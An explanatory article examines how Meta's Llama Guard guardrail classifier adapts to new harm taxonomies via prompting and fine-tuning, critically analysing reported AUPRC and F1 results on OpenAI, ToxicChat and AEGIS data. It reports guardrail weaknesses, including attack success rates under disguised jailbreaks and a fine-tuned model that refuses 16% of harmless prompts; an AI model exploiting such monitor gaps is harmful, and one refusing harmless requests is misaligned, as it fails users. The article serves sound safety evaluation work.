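# Llama Guard's adaptation to new harm taxonomies by prompting and fine-tuning

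## How Llama Guard reads a policy from its prompt

Llama Guard is a guardrail model that Meta released in December 2023. It is a language model that runs beside a chatbot and labels each user message or chatbot reply safe or unsafe, so that the product can block the unsafe ones. Companies also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, especially against users who try to defeat it, and a separate check gives some protection when it does.

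A taxonomy is the list of harm categories that a classifier looks for, such as violence or self-harm. A policy is a taxonomy together with guidelines that define what is allowed in each category. Earlier moderation classifiers learned a fixed policy in training. Llama Guard receives its policy as text in the same prompt as the conversation it judges, so a developer can edit the policy. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced the model, that it could adapt to new policies this way. How well it adapts depends a good deal on what it learned to do with the policy text during training.

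### The fixed policies of 2023

A developer who wanted a guardrail in 2023 could start with a service built for moderating online content, such as Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation API or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Each enforced one fixed policy. Perspective, for example, scored text for toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, but had no category for self-harm or illegal weapons. The companies offered these services only over the internet, so customers could not retrain them. Inan and colleagues also objected that none of the services distinguished between a user's questions and a chatbot's answers, and that all of them ran on fairly small models.

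A fixed policy is a problem because products differ in what they allow. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the games company Roblox, gives the example of dating content, which a product for adults may accept but a product for under-18s may not. No single classifier with built-in rules can serve both. Supplying the policy at the time of use has since spread, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that work from a policy the developer writes.

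### The four parts of the prompt

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the exact template. It opens with the task, which is to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the "User" or the "Agent" (the chatbot). The guidelines come next, as a numbered list of categories, each with short statements of what the chatbot should not do and what it can do. The conversation follows, and the prompt ends with the output format. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

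The same Llama Guard model can judge either the user's message or the agent's reply, and only the wording of the instruction changes. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The right answer is "safe" when the task is to judge the user, since the question breaks no rule, and "unsafe", followed by the code for Criminal Planning, when the task is to judge the agent.

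Meta trained the model on six categories. The last column below counts the user prompts that fell into each; another 7,228 were safe.

| Code | Category | Not allowed (examples) | Allowed (examples) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Violence and Hate | Helping people plan violence; slurs | Discussing historical violence | 1,750 |
| O2 | Sexual Content | Sexually explicit conversation | Sexual education and health | 283 |
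| O3 | Criminal Planning | Helping with theft, kidnapping or financial crime | Explaining how crimes happen, short of a usable roadmap | 3,915 |
| O4 | Guns and Illegal Weapons | Helping plan weapons crimes | Arguments for and against gun ownership | 166 |
| O5 | Regulated or Controlled Substances | Encouraging the use of drugs, tobacco or alcohol | The chemistry and effects of a substance | 566 |
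| O6 | Self-Harm | Describing methods; romanticising suicide | Statistics and general information | 89 |

Inan and colleagues present their taxonomy as a sample that others can replace. Meta has kept the list of categories editable in later versions of Llama Guard.

### Training the model to use the list

Inan and colleagues built the training data from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness. They kept only the first user message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who attack models to find their faults, then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. The resulting dataset had 13,997 prompts and as many responses. The researchers randomly selected three quarters of it for training and used the rest for evaluation.

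The team built Llama Guard on Llama2-7b, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models available, mainly because it is cheap to run. Training lasted 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

There is a trap in training on such data as it stands. If all six categories appear in every prompt, the list carries no information. A model could learn the six harms by heart, ignore the guidelines, and still score perfectly. Inan and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend only on the categories actually present, so they altered the training examples. Applied to the agent's reply about the tiger, the alterations work like this:

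- They drop a random number of categories that the message does not violate. Sexual Content and Self-Harm might disappear from the list. Criminal Planning is still there, so the label stays "unsafe".
- They drop every category that the message does violate, and change the label. Criminal Planning disappears, the other five categories remain, and the correct answer becomes "safe", although the agent is still recommending theft.
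- They shuffle the numbering. Criminal Planning might appear as O5, and the code in the correct answer changes to match, so the model cannot simply memorise that theft is O3.

Removing the violated category from the list can change the correct label for the same reply from unsafe to safe, so the model has to use the list to get both cases right. The paper does not report what share of examples was altered in each way, or compare the finished model with one trained without the alterations.

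This training teaches the model to apply whichever of six known categories the prompt lists, which is a narrower skill than following a new policy. Suppose a developer adds a category for gambling advice. No training example contained such a category, and any gambling message in the data that broke none of the six rules was labelled "safe" under every version of the list. The model therefore has to call something unsafe that its training treated as harmless. Rewriting a known category poses a similar problem, because the training alterations remove and renumber categories but never change a description and its labels together. Inan and colleagues say they had success with novel policies without further training. If so, the model generalised from its six categories, helped by what Llama 2 already knew about language and instructions.

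A guardrail model may still flag a message after the rule it broke is removed from the prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the broken rule and counting how often a model's verdict correctly changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail model built to take written policies, did so in 36%. *LPG* did not test Llama Guard, so this is only indirect evidence about it, but the results show that a specialised guardrail model can do worse at this than a general one, apparently because it has learned to react to the content whatever the rules are.

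### Zero-shot and few-shot adaptation

There are two ways to adapt Llama Guard without training it. In zero-shot adaptation, the developer puts the new category names in the prompt, with or without descriptions. Few-shot adaptation adds two to four labelled examples for each category. Some of the examples are unsafe and some are safe, and the safe ones are "hard negatives", messages that look like violations but are not. The model's weights do not change in either case. The paper does not include a complete few-shot prompt, and a user who requested one in a Hugging Face thread, *Release few-shot prompting example*, got no answer there. Anyone repeating the few-shot test therefore has to guess at the layout. (Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on data labelled under the new policy.)

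A test is on-policy if its labels follow the policy the model was trained on, and off-policy if they follow a different one. Claims about adaptation depend on off-policy tests, which are harder to interpret because two policies can use the same name for categories that cover different content.

### From a word to a score

Llama Guard writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token of the answer gives the whole verdict. Before choosing that token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the probability of "unsafe" is the unsafe score. According to Meta's model card, users choose the threshold, the score above which they treat a message as unsafe.

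In practice many people rescale the score so that the two words' probabilities add up to 1. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write this as

unsafe score = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

where u and s are the raw numbers (logits) that the model computes for "unsafe" and "safe". With s = 2 and u = 0, the score is about 0.12. Meta's documents do not spell the calculation out. jaimebellver, in *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat*, described the same rescaling while trying to reproduce one of the paper's results, asked how to do it properly, and received no official reply. The choice should matter little as long as the model puts nearly all its probability on these two words.

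The score is a poor guide to how likely a message is to violate the policy. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard made most of its predictions on one set of user prompts with 90% to 100% confidence. Across seven such datasets, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 28.5 percentage points.

Because the policy sits in the prompt, a tester can also evaluate one category alone. The tester lists only that category, runs every message through the model, and uses the unsafe score as the score for the category. Messages that violate other categories count as safe in this test, so the model should not flag them. Inan and colleagues could not test the moderation services this way, because users cannot instruct those services to look for a single category from another taxonomy. For the services, they used an easier test that left out messages from the other categories, and they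 acknowledge that this can inflate the results.

### AUPRC, F1 and the threshold

At a given threshold, a classifier's precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe messages that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

For Guns and Illegal Weapons, the paper reports a recall of 0.943, a precision of 0.611 and an F1 of 0.742 on Meta's own test prompts at a threshold of 0.5. Llama Guard caught nearly all the weapons violations, but about four in ten of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Violations of this kind are rare in the data, so a modest number of false alarms is enough to lower precision. The paper does not separate false alarms on harmless messages from those on messages that broke an unlisted rule, and only the latter would show that the model was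 not following the list of categories in its prompt.

Most of the paper's results use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold. It measures how well the scores rank unsafe messages above safe ones. A common way to calculate it is average precision, for which scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used software library, has the formula

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

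Here Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. Take five messages, ordered from the highest unsafe score to the lowest, of which two are really unsafe, and lower the threshold past one message at a time:

| Messages flagged | Latest message is really | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | unsafe | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | safe | 1/2 | 1 |
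| 5 | safe | 2/5 | 1 |

Only the rows where recall rises add to the sum. Recall rises by 0.5 at both the first and third messages, so average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Swapping the second and third messages would put both unsafe ones first and raise average precision to 1.0.

AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. Suppose two unsafe messages score 0.40 and 0.30, and three safe ones score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The ranking is perfect, so AUPRC is 1.0. But every score is below 0.5, so "safe" is always the more likely word, and a developer who simply reads the model's answers will see "safe" for all five messages. Recall and F1 are then both zero. With a threshold of 0.25, the same scores give an F1 of 1.

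The choice of threshold matters most when the policy differs from the one Llama Guard was trained on, because the best threshold may no longer be 0.5. Inan and colleagues report their adaptation results, including those on OpenAI's moderation categories, as AUPRC, which measures how well the model ranks messages. A developer who wants yes-or-no decisions under a new policy still has to find a threshold, which requires some messages already labelled under that policy.

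## Prompting tests on OpenAI's moderation categories

The Llama Guard paper's main test of adaptation by prompting uses the OpenAI moderation dataset. Inan and colleagues ran the model on the same texts with three prompts: one with Llama Guard's own policy, one with OpenAI's categories, and one with those categories plus examples. The score rose with each change of prompt, and with examples Llama Guard did slightly better than OpenAI's own moderation service. These results don't clearly show that the model was following OpenAI's policy, because the test mostly rewards recognising content that both Meta and OpenAI consider harmful.

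### Three prompts, one set of texts

The dataset contains 1,680 texts that OpenAI labelled for eight categories: sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, threatening hate, harassment, self-harm, violence and graphic violence. A text can have several labels, and it counts as unsafe in the overall score if it has any of them. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a benchmark that combines 40 safety datasets, reports that 31% of this dataset's texts are unsafe. A model that ranked the texts at random would get an AUPRC of about 0.31, because about 31% of the texts it flagged would be unsafe at any threshold.

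| System | Policy in the prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | Its own six categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, zero-shot | OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, few-shot | OpenAI's categories with descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | None; it learned its policy in training | 0.856 |
| Perspective API | None; it learned its policy in training | 0.787 |

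The paper is inconsistent about whether the zero-shot prompt described OpenAI's categories. Its results table mentions only the categories, but elsewhere Inan and colleagues write that they also included a brief description. If the zero-shot prompt had no descriptions, the few-shot prompt added both descriptions and examples, and it is unclear which of them helped raise the score from 0.847 to 0.872.

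Inan and colleagues conclude that prompting adapts Llama Guard effectively and takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. They also point out that OpenAI's service had an advantage, since OpenAI trained it on data with the same characteristics as the test data. Matching the service is a good result for a model that was never trained on OpenAI's labels.

### Scoring one category at a time

The researchers also tested each OpenAI category alone, counting violations of the other categories as safe. AUPRC was lower than in the overall test, mainly because flagging a harmful text under the wrong category now counted as an error. For example, if the prompt lists only violence, flagging a text that is hateful but not violent is a false positive. Violations of a single category are also rarer than violations of any kind, so even a random ranking would have a lower AUPRC.

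Llama Guard's training explains some of the confusion. It learned violence and hate as one category, so it was not trained to distinguish hate, threatening hate and violence. Its policy also had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors.

Few-shot prompting reduced the shortfall on individual categories compared with zero-shot prompting. This is better evidence of adaptation than the overall score, because to do well on a single category, a model has to separate that kind of harm from others rather than flag everything that looks harmful. The examples apparently helped Llama Guard make that distinction.

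### How a model could ignore the policy and still score well

In the overall test, any flag on an unsafe text counts as correct, whatever category prompted it. This would matter little if the two policies covered very different content, but they overlap heavily. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, matched OpenAI's labels to the categories Llama Guard uses by default:

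| OpenAI's categories | Nearest Llama Guard category |
|---|---|
| Hate, threatening hate, harassment, violence, graphic violence | Violence and Hate |
| Sexual content, sexual content involving minors | Sexual Content |
| Self-harm | Self-Harm |
| No counterpart | Criminal Planning; Guns and Illegal Weapons; Regulated or Controlled Substances |

All eight of OpenAI's categories fit, at least roughly, into three of Llama Guard's six. A version of Llama Guard that applied its trained policy regardless of the prompt would still catch most of the unsafe texts. It would score 0.837, the same as with no adaptation and only 0.019 below OpenAI's service. Perspective also did fairly well, scoring 0.787 with no adaptation and no category for self-harm. The overall score mainly measures the ability to detect content that is harmful by most standards.

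Texts on which the two policies disagree would show whether Llama Guard follows its prompt. For example, a request for help buying cocaine violates Llama Guard's policy but fits none of OpenAI's eight categories, so a model that follows its prompt should flag it under the first policy and pass it under the second. Inan and colleagues do not report how many such texts the dataset contains, or how often the model classified them differently under the two policies.

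Llama Guard's scores differed across the three conditions, so the prompt had some effect. But changing a prompt can alter a model's verdicts without improving its understanding of the policy. Besides deleting rules from several models' prompts, Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, which leaves the policy unchanged. Shuffling lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% and raised that of GuardReasoner-3B, another guardrail model, from 60.7% to 67.1%. These results measure accuracy rather than AUPRC, and neither model is Llama Guard, but shifts this large from reordering alone make it hard to conclude much from Llama Guard's AUPRC gain of 0.010.

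Image guardrail models have a similar problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models could often detect risky images but did not consistently change their verdict when a different policy applied to the same image. The paper treats recognising unsafe content and responding to a changed policy as separate capabilities, and a safe-or-unsafe score under one policy measures only recognition.

The paper's interpretation has some support. The scores rise in the order one would expect if the model were using what it was told about OpenAI's policy, and the examples improved scores on individual categories as well as overall. If the changes were only noise from rewording the prompt, there would be no particular reason for both to improve together. The few-shot result is therefore more persuasive than the zero-shot one, but it is also missing the most details.

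### Missing details in the few-shot result

The paper gives no error ranges. Treating AUPRC as a proportion measured on the 520 or so unsafe texts gives a rough 95% margin of about ±0.03 on each score. The margins on the differences between the three Llama Guard scores are probably smaller, because those scores come from the same texts. Even so, the zero-shot gain of 0.010 could well be due to chance, and so could the few-shot model's lead of 0.016 over OpenAI's service. The full gain of 0.035 from no adaptation to the few-shot prompt is less likely to be due to chance.

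Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports results for Llama Guard 3, a later version, on the same dataset with original and corrected labels. The correction lowered F1 from 0.797 to 0.777. This drop is twice the size of the zero-shot gain, though the gain was measured in AUPRC, which is not directly comparable to F1.

Inan and colleagues also do not explain where the few-shot examples came from. With two to four examples per category, a prompt covering the dataset's eight categories would need 16 to 32. If the team took them from the 1,680 test texts and did not remove them before scoring, the prompt included the correct labels for some of the texts being scored. Taking examples from elsewhere would avoid that problem, but the choice of examples would still affect the score. Inan and colleagues report a single few-shot score, without indicating how much it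 would vary with a different set of examples or whether they tried several sets and kept the best.

The few-shot prompt, which the paper leaves out, would settle some of these questions. No replication of the 0.872 appears to have been published. Meta kept working on the problem. According to a reply in the Hugging Face thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, synthetic training data made the second version adapt better to taxonomies such as OpenAI's.

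### Re-runs by other researchers

Several teams have run the original Llama Guard on the OpenAI dataset, usually as a baseline for their own systems. None reports using few-shot examples, but their results show how much the score varies without any attempt to adapt the model.

Ghosh and colleagues got an AUPRC of 0.845 with Llama Guard's default taxonomy and describe this as reproducing Meta's result. Meta got 0.837 with the default taxonomy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, so their score is closer to Meta's adapted result even though their set-up matches the unadapted one. The two unadapted runs differ by 0.008, almost as much as Meta's zero-shot gain of 0.010.

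*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), which proposes detecting harmful requests from a chatbot's own refusal signals, also used Llama Guard's default instructions. It reports a score of 0.847, the same as Meta's adapted score to three decimal places. *RigorLLM* (2024), which introduces a guardrail designed to resist attacks, reports a lower score of 0.816. It tested on 1,551 of the 1,680 texts and set the rest aside to develop its own system.

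| Test | Policy in the prompt | Llama Guard on OpenAI data | OpenAI's service on OpenAI data | Llama Guard on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | Llama Guard's own | 0.837 | 0.856 | Not reported |
| Inan and colleagues | The dataset's own | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.626 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama Guard's own | 0.845 | Not re-run | 0.664 |
| *Toxicity Detection for Free* | Default instructions | 0.847 | 0.870 | 0.701 |
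| *RigorLLM* | Not stated | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.798 |

OpenAI's service is a useful comparison because users cannot change its policy. Its scores range from 0.836 to 0.870, and this spread of 0.034 is about as large as Llama Guard's entire gain from few-shot prompting. Some of the spread may come from updates to the service, since Inan and colleagues counted 11 categories in it and *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports 18.

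The re-runs don't refute Meta's finding. Meta presumably ran its three prompts with the same code, and a comparison within one set-up is more reliable than a comparison across papers. But the re-runs do show that undocumented implementation details can affect results as much as putting OpenAI's categories in the prompt.

The results on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user messages to chatbots, are harder to reconcile with the claim. Meta put ToxicChat's own definition of toxicity in the prompt and got 0.626. Ghosh and colleagues kept the default taxonomy and got 0.664, and *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports 0.701 with the default instructions. If adaptation worked as described, the model should score higher with the dataset's own policy than with a different one, but in these results it scored lower.

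One possible explanation is that adaptation hurt performance. Meta trained Llama Guard on six categories with detailed guidelines, then replaced them in the adapted prompt with a brief description of an unfamiliar policy. That may have made the model less sensitive to some of the messages that ToxicChat counts as toxic. A quarter of the toxic messages in ToxicChat's test set are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training.

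Differences in method could also be responsible. Ghosh and colleagues used their own implementation, and Meta has not published the ToxicChat prompt or the code for its scores. The two teams may have formatted the messages differently, used different versions of the data, or extracted the score differently, as other papers have. *Toxicity Detection for Free* subtracted the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe", which ranks messages in the same order as the rescaled unsafe score. *RigorLLM* used the unscaled probability of "unsafe", which can give a different order if the model puts much probability on other words. Two users who replied to jaimebellver also had trouble with the ToxicChat result. Telling which explanation is right would require running both prompts in the same set-up.

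The much higher score of 0.798 in *RigorLLM* is probably due to its test sample. *RigorLLM* used only the first 1,000 messages of the ToxicChat test set, of which 22% are toxic, compared with 7% of the full set. A higher share of toxic messages raises AUPRC even if the model is no better at telling them from harmless ones. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Llama Guard caught about 91% of the toxic messages at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. With 7% of messages toxic, those rates give a precision of about 41%. With 22% toxic, they give about 72%. AUPRC figures from samples with different shares of toxic messages are therefore not comparable, even when both samples come from ToxicChat.

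### GuardBench and the wording of a policy

Bassani and Sanchez did not use AUPRC in their benchmark because they found that it favors precision over recall and so hides important differences between models. They don't show the analysis behind this finding, but results in the Llama Guard paper illustrate the concern. On Meta's own test prompts, OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.764, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only a quarter of the unsafe prompts and had an F1 of 0.389. A lower threshold would have caught more, so the low F1 is partly due to a poor choice of threshold.

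GuardBench reports an F1 of 0.744 for Llama Guard on the OpenAI dataset. Its experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of about the same size that was not trained as a guardrail, is more relevant to adaptation. Bassani and Sanchez first gave the model the moderation prompt its makers recommend, and it scored 0.720. They then replaced the policy with the one from MD-Judge, a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on safety data to serve as a guardrail. The score rose to 0.779, higher than Llama Guard's and slightly higher than MD-Judge's own score of 0.774.

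According to Bassani and Sanchez, the two policies overlap significantly in content but differ in wording and structure. The same change raised Mistral's F1 from 0.415 to 0.671 on ToxicChat but lowered it from 0.648 to 0.427 on HarmfulQA, a set of multi-turn conversations.

This may support adaptation by prompting, since it shows that a policy's wording strongly affects what a model flags. But it also weakens the inference from Llama Guard's results. Mistral's agreement with OpenAI's labels improved by 0.059 even though neither of the policies it was given was OpenAI's, presumably because the new wording made it better at recognising harm in general, or moved its cut-off between safe and unsafe closer to OpenAI's. A higher score after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted the policy behind the labels.

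The experiment also shows that a guardrail model does not need specialised training to do well on this dataset. Bassani and Sanchez note that earlier papers on guardrail models, including the Llama Guard paper, lacked comparisons with general-purpose models. Inan and colleagues did compare Llama Guard with GPT-4, but only on Meta's own test data. Bassani and Sanchez did not try the same change of policy on Llama Guard, and they acknowledge that they did not test any model on a policy substantively different from its makers' own, such as a more permissive one.

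## Fine-tuning tests on new taxonomies

In published tests, fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's scores more than prompting did. But models without Llama Guard's training have performed at least as well when fine-tuned on the same data, and in one test, changing the threshold could have produced most of the gain.

### The ToxicChat experiment

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. They did the same with Llama2-7b, the model they had built Llama Guard from, to see whether learning one taxonomy helps or hinders a model in learning another. It helped, as Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to do about as well as Llama2-7b did with all of it.

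ToxicChat has 5,082 training messages, so 20% is about 1,000. If 7% of them are toxic, as in the test set, Llama Guard caught up after fine-tuning on only about 70 toxic examples.

The Llama Guard paper shows these results only as a chart. In the Samsung paper *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) estimated from the chart that Llama Guard scored about 0.81 and Llama2-7b about 0.78 when each was trained on all the data. Llama Guard had scored 0.626 before this training. *LoRA-Guard* lists the 0.81 beside Samsung's own results, but it is Meta's result, not a replication.

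Llama Guard gained about 0.18 from fine-tuning on ToxicChat, much more than the 0.035 it gained from few-shot prompting on the OpenAI dataset, though it also had more room to improve on ToxicChat. With all the data, it leads Llama2-7b by only about 0.03, and Inan and colleagues do not report repeated runs. When Elesedy and colleagues trained their own Llama 2 guardrail on ToxicChat with three different random seeds, its AUPRC varied by 0.05. The lead at full data could therefore be chance, which makes the result with 20% of the data more interesting.

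### Where the head start came from

The chart shows Llama2-7b at zero before any training on ToxicChat. Inan and colleagues assigned that score by convention because the model produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Even a random ranking would score about 0.07 on ToxicChat. The researchers could also have scored Llama2-7b by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two words. The gap between its 0 and Llama Guard's 0.626 is therefore almost no evidence of how well the two models recognise toxic messages.

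*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) got usable answers from the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, by telling it to answer "safe" or "unsafe". It caught 82% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were toxic, for an F1 of 0.373. Llama Guard's F1 was 0.517, a much smaller lead than the chart's starting points suggest.

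Llama Guard began the ToxicChat experiment with at least three possible advantages. It had already been trained to answer in the required format. Its training data included about 10,500 user messages labelled for harm, roughly twice as many as in ToxicChat's whole training set, and as many chatbot replies. It had also been trained on lists of categories that changed from one example to the next, the only one of the three advantages specific to changing taxonomies.

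The answer format probably explains the gap before fine-tuning but little of the gap afterwards, because a few hundred examples should be enough to teach a model to answer with one of two words. General training in detecting harm is a more likely explanation for the faster learning. To separate this from skill with taxonomies, the paper would need another control, a copy of Llama2-7b trained on Meta's data with the same six categories in every prompt. This copy would learn the format and the harms without any training on changing lists of categories. If it then learned ToxicChat as fast as Llama Guard did, that would show that training on changing lists had not helped. Another copy, trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on an unrelated task, would show how much the format matters.

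Two other results suggest that a model can learn ToxicChat quickly without any practice with taxonomies. Xie and colleagues' method pairs each message with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe messages tend to produce similar gradients. A simple classifier trained on these similarities reached an AUPRC of 0.816 on ToxicChat, and with 20% of the training data it roughly matched Llama Guard trained on all of it. The underlying model, Llama 2 chat, had no guardrail training, but the method relies on the chat model's safety training. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to expose excessive caution, the method's AUPRC fell from 0.936 to 0.574 with the version of Llama 2 that lacks safety training.

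Elesedy and colleagues scored higher still, with a median AUPRC of 0.91, by adding a small set of trainable weights and a scoring layer to Llama 2 chat and training them on ToxicChat alone.

| System | Training on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | None | 0.626 |
| Llama2-7b | All weights, full data | About 0.78 |
| Llama Guard | All weights, full data | About 0.81 |
| Llama 2 chat, Xie and colleagues | Simple classifier, full data | 0.816 |
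| Llama 2 chat, Elesedy and colleagues | Small added weights, full data | 0.91 |

The 0.91 isn't directly comparable with the 0.81 because Elesedy and colleagues gave their model the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message, tuned its settings on held-out data, and used a version of ToxicChat released after Meta's paper. Even so, these numbers give a developer with 5,000 labelled messages little reason to start from Llama Guard.

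A model fine-tuned on one fixed policy can also learn to ignore the policy text. Meta altered the original training examples to prevent this. Inan and colleagues don't describe doing the same for ToxicChat, which has only a toxic-or-not label, and they don't test whether the fine-tuned model still responds to a developer's edits to its prompt.

### AEGIS and a larger taxonomy

Ghosh and colleagues ran the main test from outside Meta. They fine-tuned Llama Guard on 11,000 samples labelled under NVIDIA's taxonomy, which has 13 main risk categories and 9 sparse ones. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, a scaled product of two narrow matrices. They set the rank of these matrices to 16 and trained for three passes through the data.

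NVIDIA's AEGIS taxonomy separated violence from hate and added categories such as privacy, harassment and profanity, but it deliberately kept the categories that existing taxonomies, including Llama Guard's, had in common. NVIDIA took the user messages from Anthropic's harmlessness data, as Meta had for Llama Guard. AEGIS is therefore a test of a moderately different policy on a similar kind of text.

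Annotators could label a message "Needs Caution" if there was too little context to decide whether it was safe. Ghosh and colleagues trained two models, a defensive one that learned to treat such messages as unsafe and a permissive one that learned to treat them as safe.

| Model | AEGIS: AUPRC / F1 | OpenAI: AUPRC / F1 | ToxicChat: AUPRC / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no fine-tuning | 0.930 / 0.62 | 0.845 / 0.76 | 0.664 / 0.58 |
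| Defensive | 0.941 / 0.85 | 0.844 / 0.68 | 0.699 / 0.64 |
| Permissive | 0.941 / 0.76 | 0.847 / 0.77 | 0.703 / 0.68 |

The first row comes from Llama Guard with Meta's default policy in its prompt, while the fine-tuned models had NVIDIA's policy in theirs, so the comparison changes both the prompt and the weights. Ghosh and colleagues did not report a score for the original model with NVIDIA's policy in the prompt, so their results don't show how much of the improvement zero-shot adaptation alone would have achieved.

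### Better ranking or a moved threshold

On AEGIS's own test set, AUPRC rose by only 0.011, while F1 rose by 0.23 for the defensive model and 0.14 for the permissive one. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard already ranked most unsafe messages above safe ones, but it labelled too many unsafe messages "safe". Training mostly moved its threshold for labelling a message "unsafe".

A short calculation supports this reading. If a model's F1 never exceeds F at any threshold, then its precision at recall R can be at most

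F × R / (2R − F)

wherever that is below 1. With F = 0.80, the area under this ceiling is 0.930, exactly the AUPRC of the original Llama Guard. So some threshold must have given the original model an F1 of about 0.80 or more, with no training at all. That would account for roughly 0.18 of the defensive model's gain of 0.23, and it is higher than the permissive model's F1 of 0.76. (This assumes that Ghosh and colleagues used the same labels for both measures.) Finding that threshold takes labelled messages too, but far fewer than 11,000.

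High scores on this test set are also easier to get than they look. Of its 1,199 items, 639 are unsafe, 412 are safe and 148 are marked "Needs Caution". A classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on how the "Needs Caution" items are counted. Perspective had an AUPRC of 0.860 on this test but an F1 of 0.24, another case of decent ranking with a badly placed threshold.

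Ghosh and colleagues do not explain how they scored the 148 ambiguous items. If they counted them as unsafe, the defensive model had an advantage because it was trained to do the same, which would fit its higher F1. But the ambiguous items can't account for the original model's low F1, because a classifier that labeled all 148 safe and got everything else right would still score 0.90.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper introducing a competing guardrail model, reports a smaller gain in a retest. On AEGIS prompts, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.741, the defensive model 0.848 and the permissive one 0.829. The defensive model's score agrees with NVIDIA's, but the original's is 0.12 higher, which cuts the defensive model's improvement to about 0.11. The retest used AEGIS to test user prompts, so it may have left out the items that include chatbot replies, or scored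 the ambiguous items differently.

On ToxicChat, by contrast, fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's AUPRC from 0.626 to about 0.81, a gain that changing the threshold could not produce. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked many toxic messages below harmless ones, perhaps because ToxicChat includes so many attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. Fine-tuning seems to improve a model's judgement more when the new data is further from what the model already ranks well.

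### Performance under other policies

Adapting a model to one policy could worsen its performance under others. On the OpenAI dataset, AEGIS's fine-tuning left the ranking of examples almost unchanged, but the defensive model's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.68. A developer could probably recover the lost F1 by raising the threshold. On ToxicChat, both AEGIS models improved in AUPRC and F1, although neither was trained on that dataset.

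Rao and colleagues tested the same models more widely and found a larger loss. The scores below are F1.

| Test | Llama Guard | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 0.616 | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| OpenAI texts | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.747 |
| *WildGuard*'s disguised attacks and harmless look-alikes | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.629 |
| BeaverTails, chatbot replies | 0.671 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
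| XSTest, chatbot replies | 0.820 | 0.528 | 0.604 |

The drop on XSTest replies is the most worrying result. Rao and colleagues also used the models to detect refusals, counting a reply as a refusal if the model called it safe. On XSTest's harmful prompts, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.812 at this task and the defensive model 0.369. The defensive model apparently flagged many proper refusals as unsafe. NVIDIA's annotators labelled each dialogue as a whole, so a harmful question followed by a polite refusal could count as unsafe. Meta had specifically trained Llama Guard to judge a reply separately from the question, and if NVIDIA's labelling is the cause, fine-tuning weakened that ability.

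The defensive and permissive models also raised false alarms. Rao and colleagues placed several guardrails around a chatbot called Tulu-2 and sent it disguised harmful requests, along with 250 harmless prompts written in the same style. With no guardrail, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded and the chatbot refused none of the harmless prompts. The defensive model cut successful attacks to 12.4% but caused refusals of 16% of the harmless prompts. With the permissive model, 32.7% of attacks succeeded and 3.6% of the harmless prompts were refused. The test did not include the original Llama Guard.

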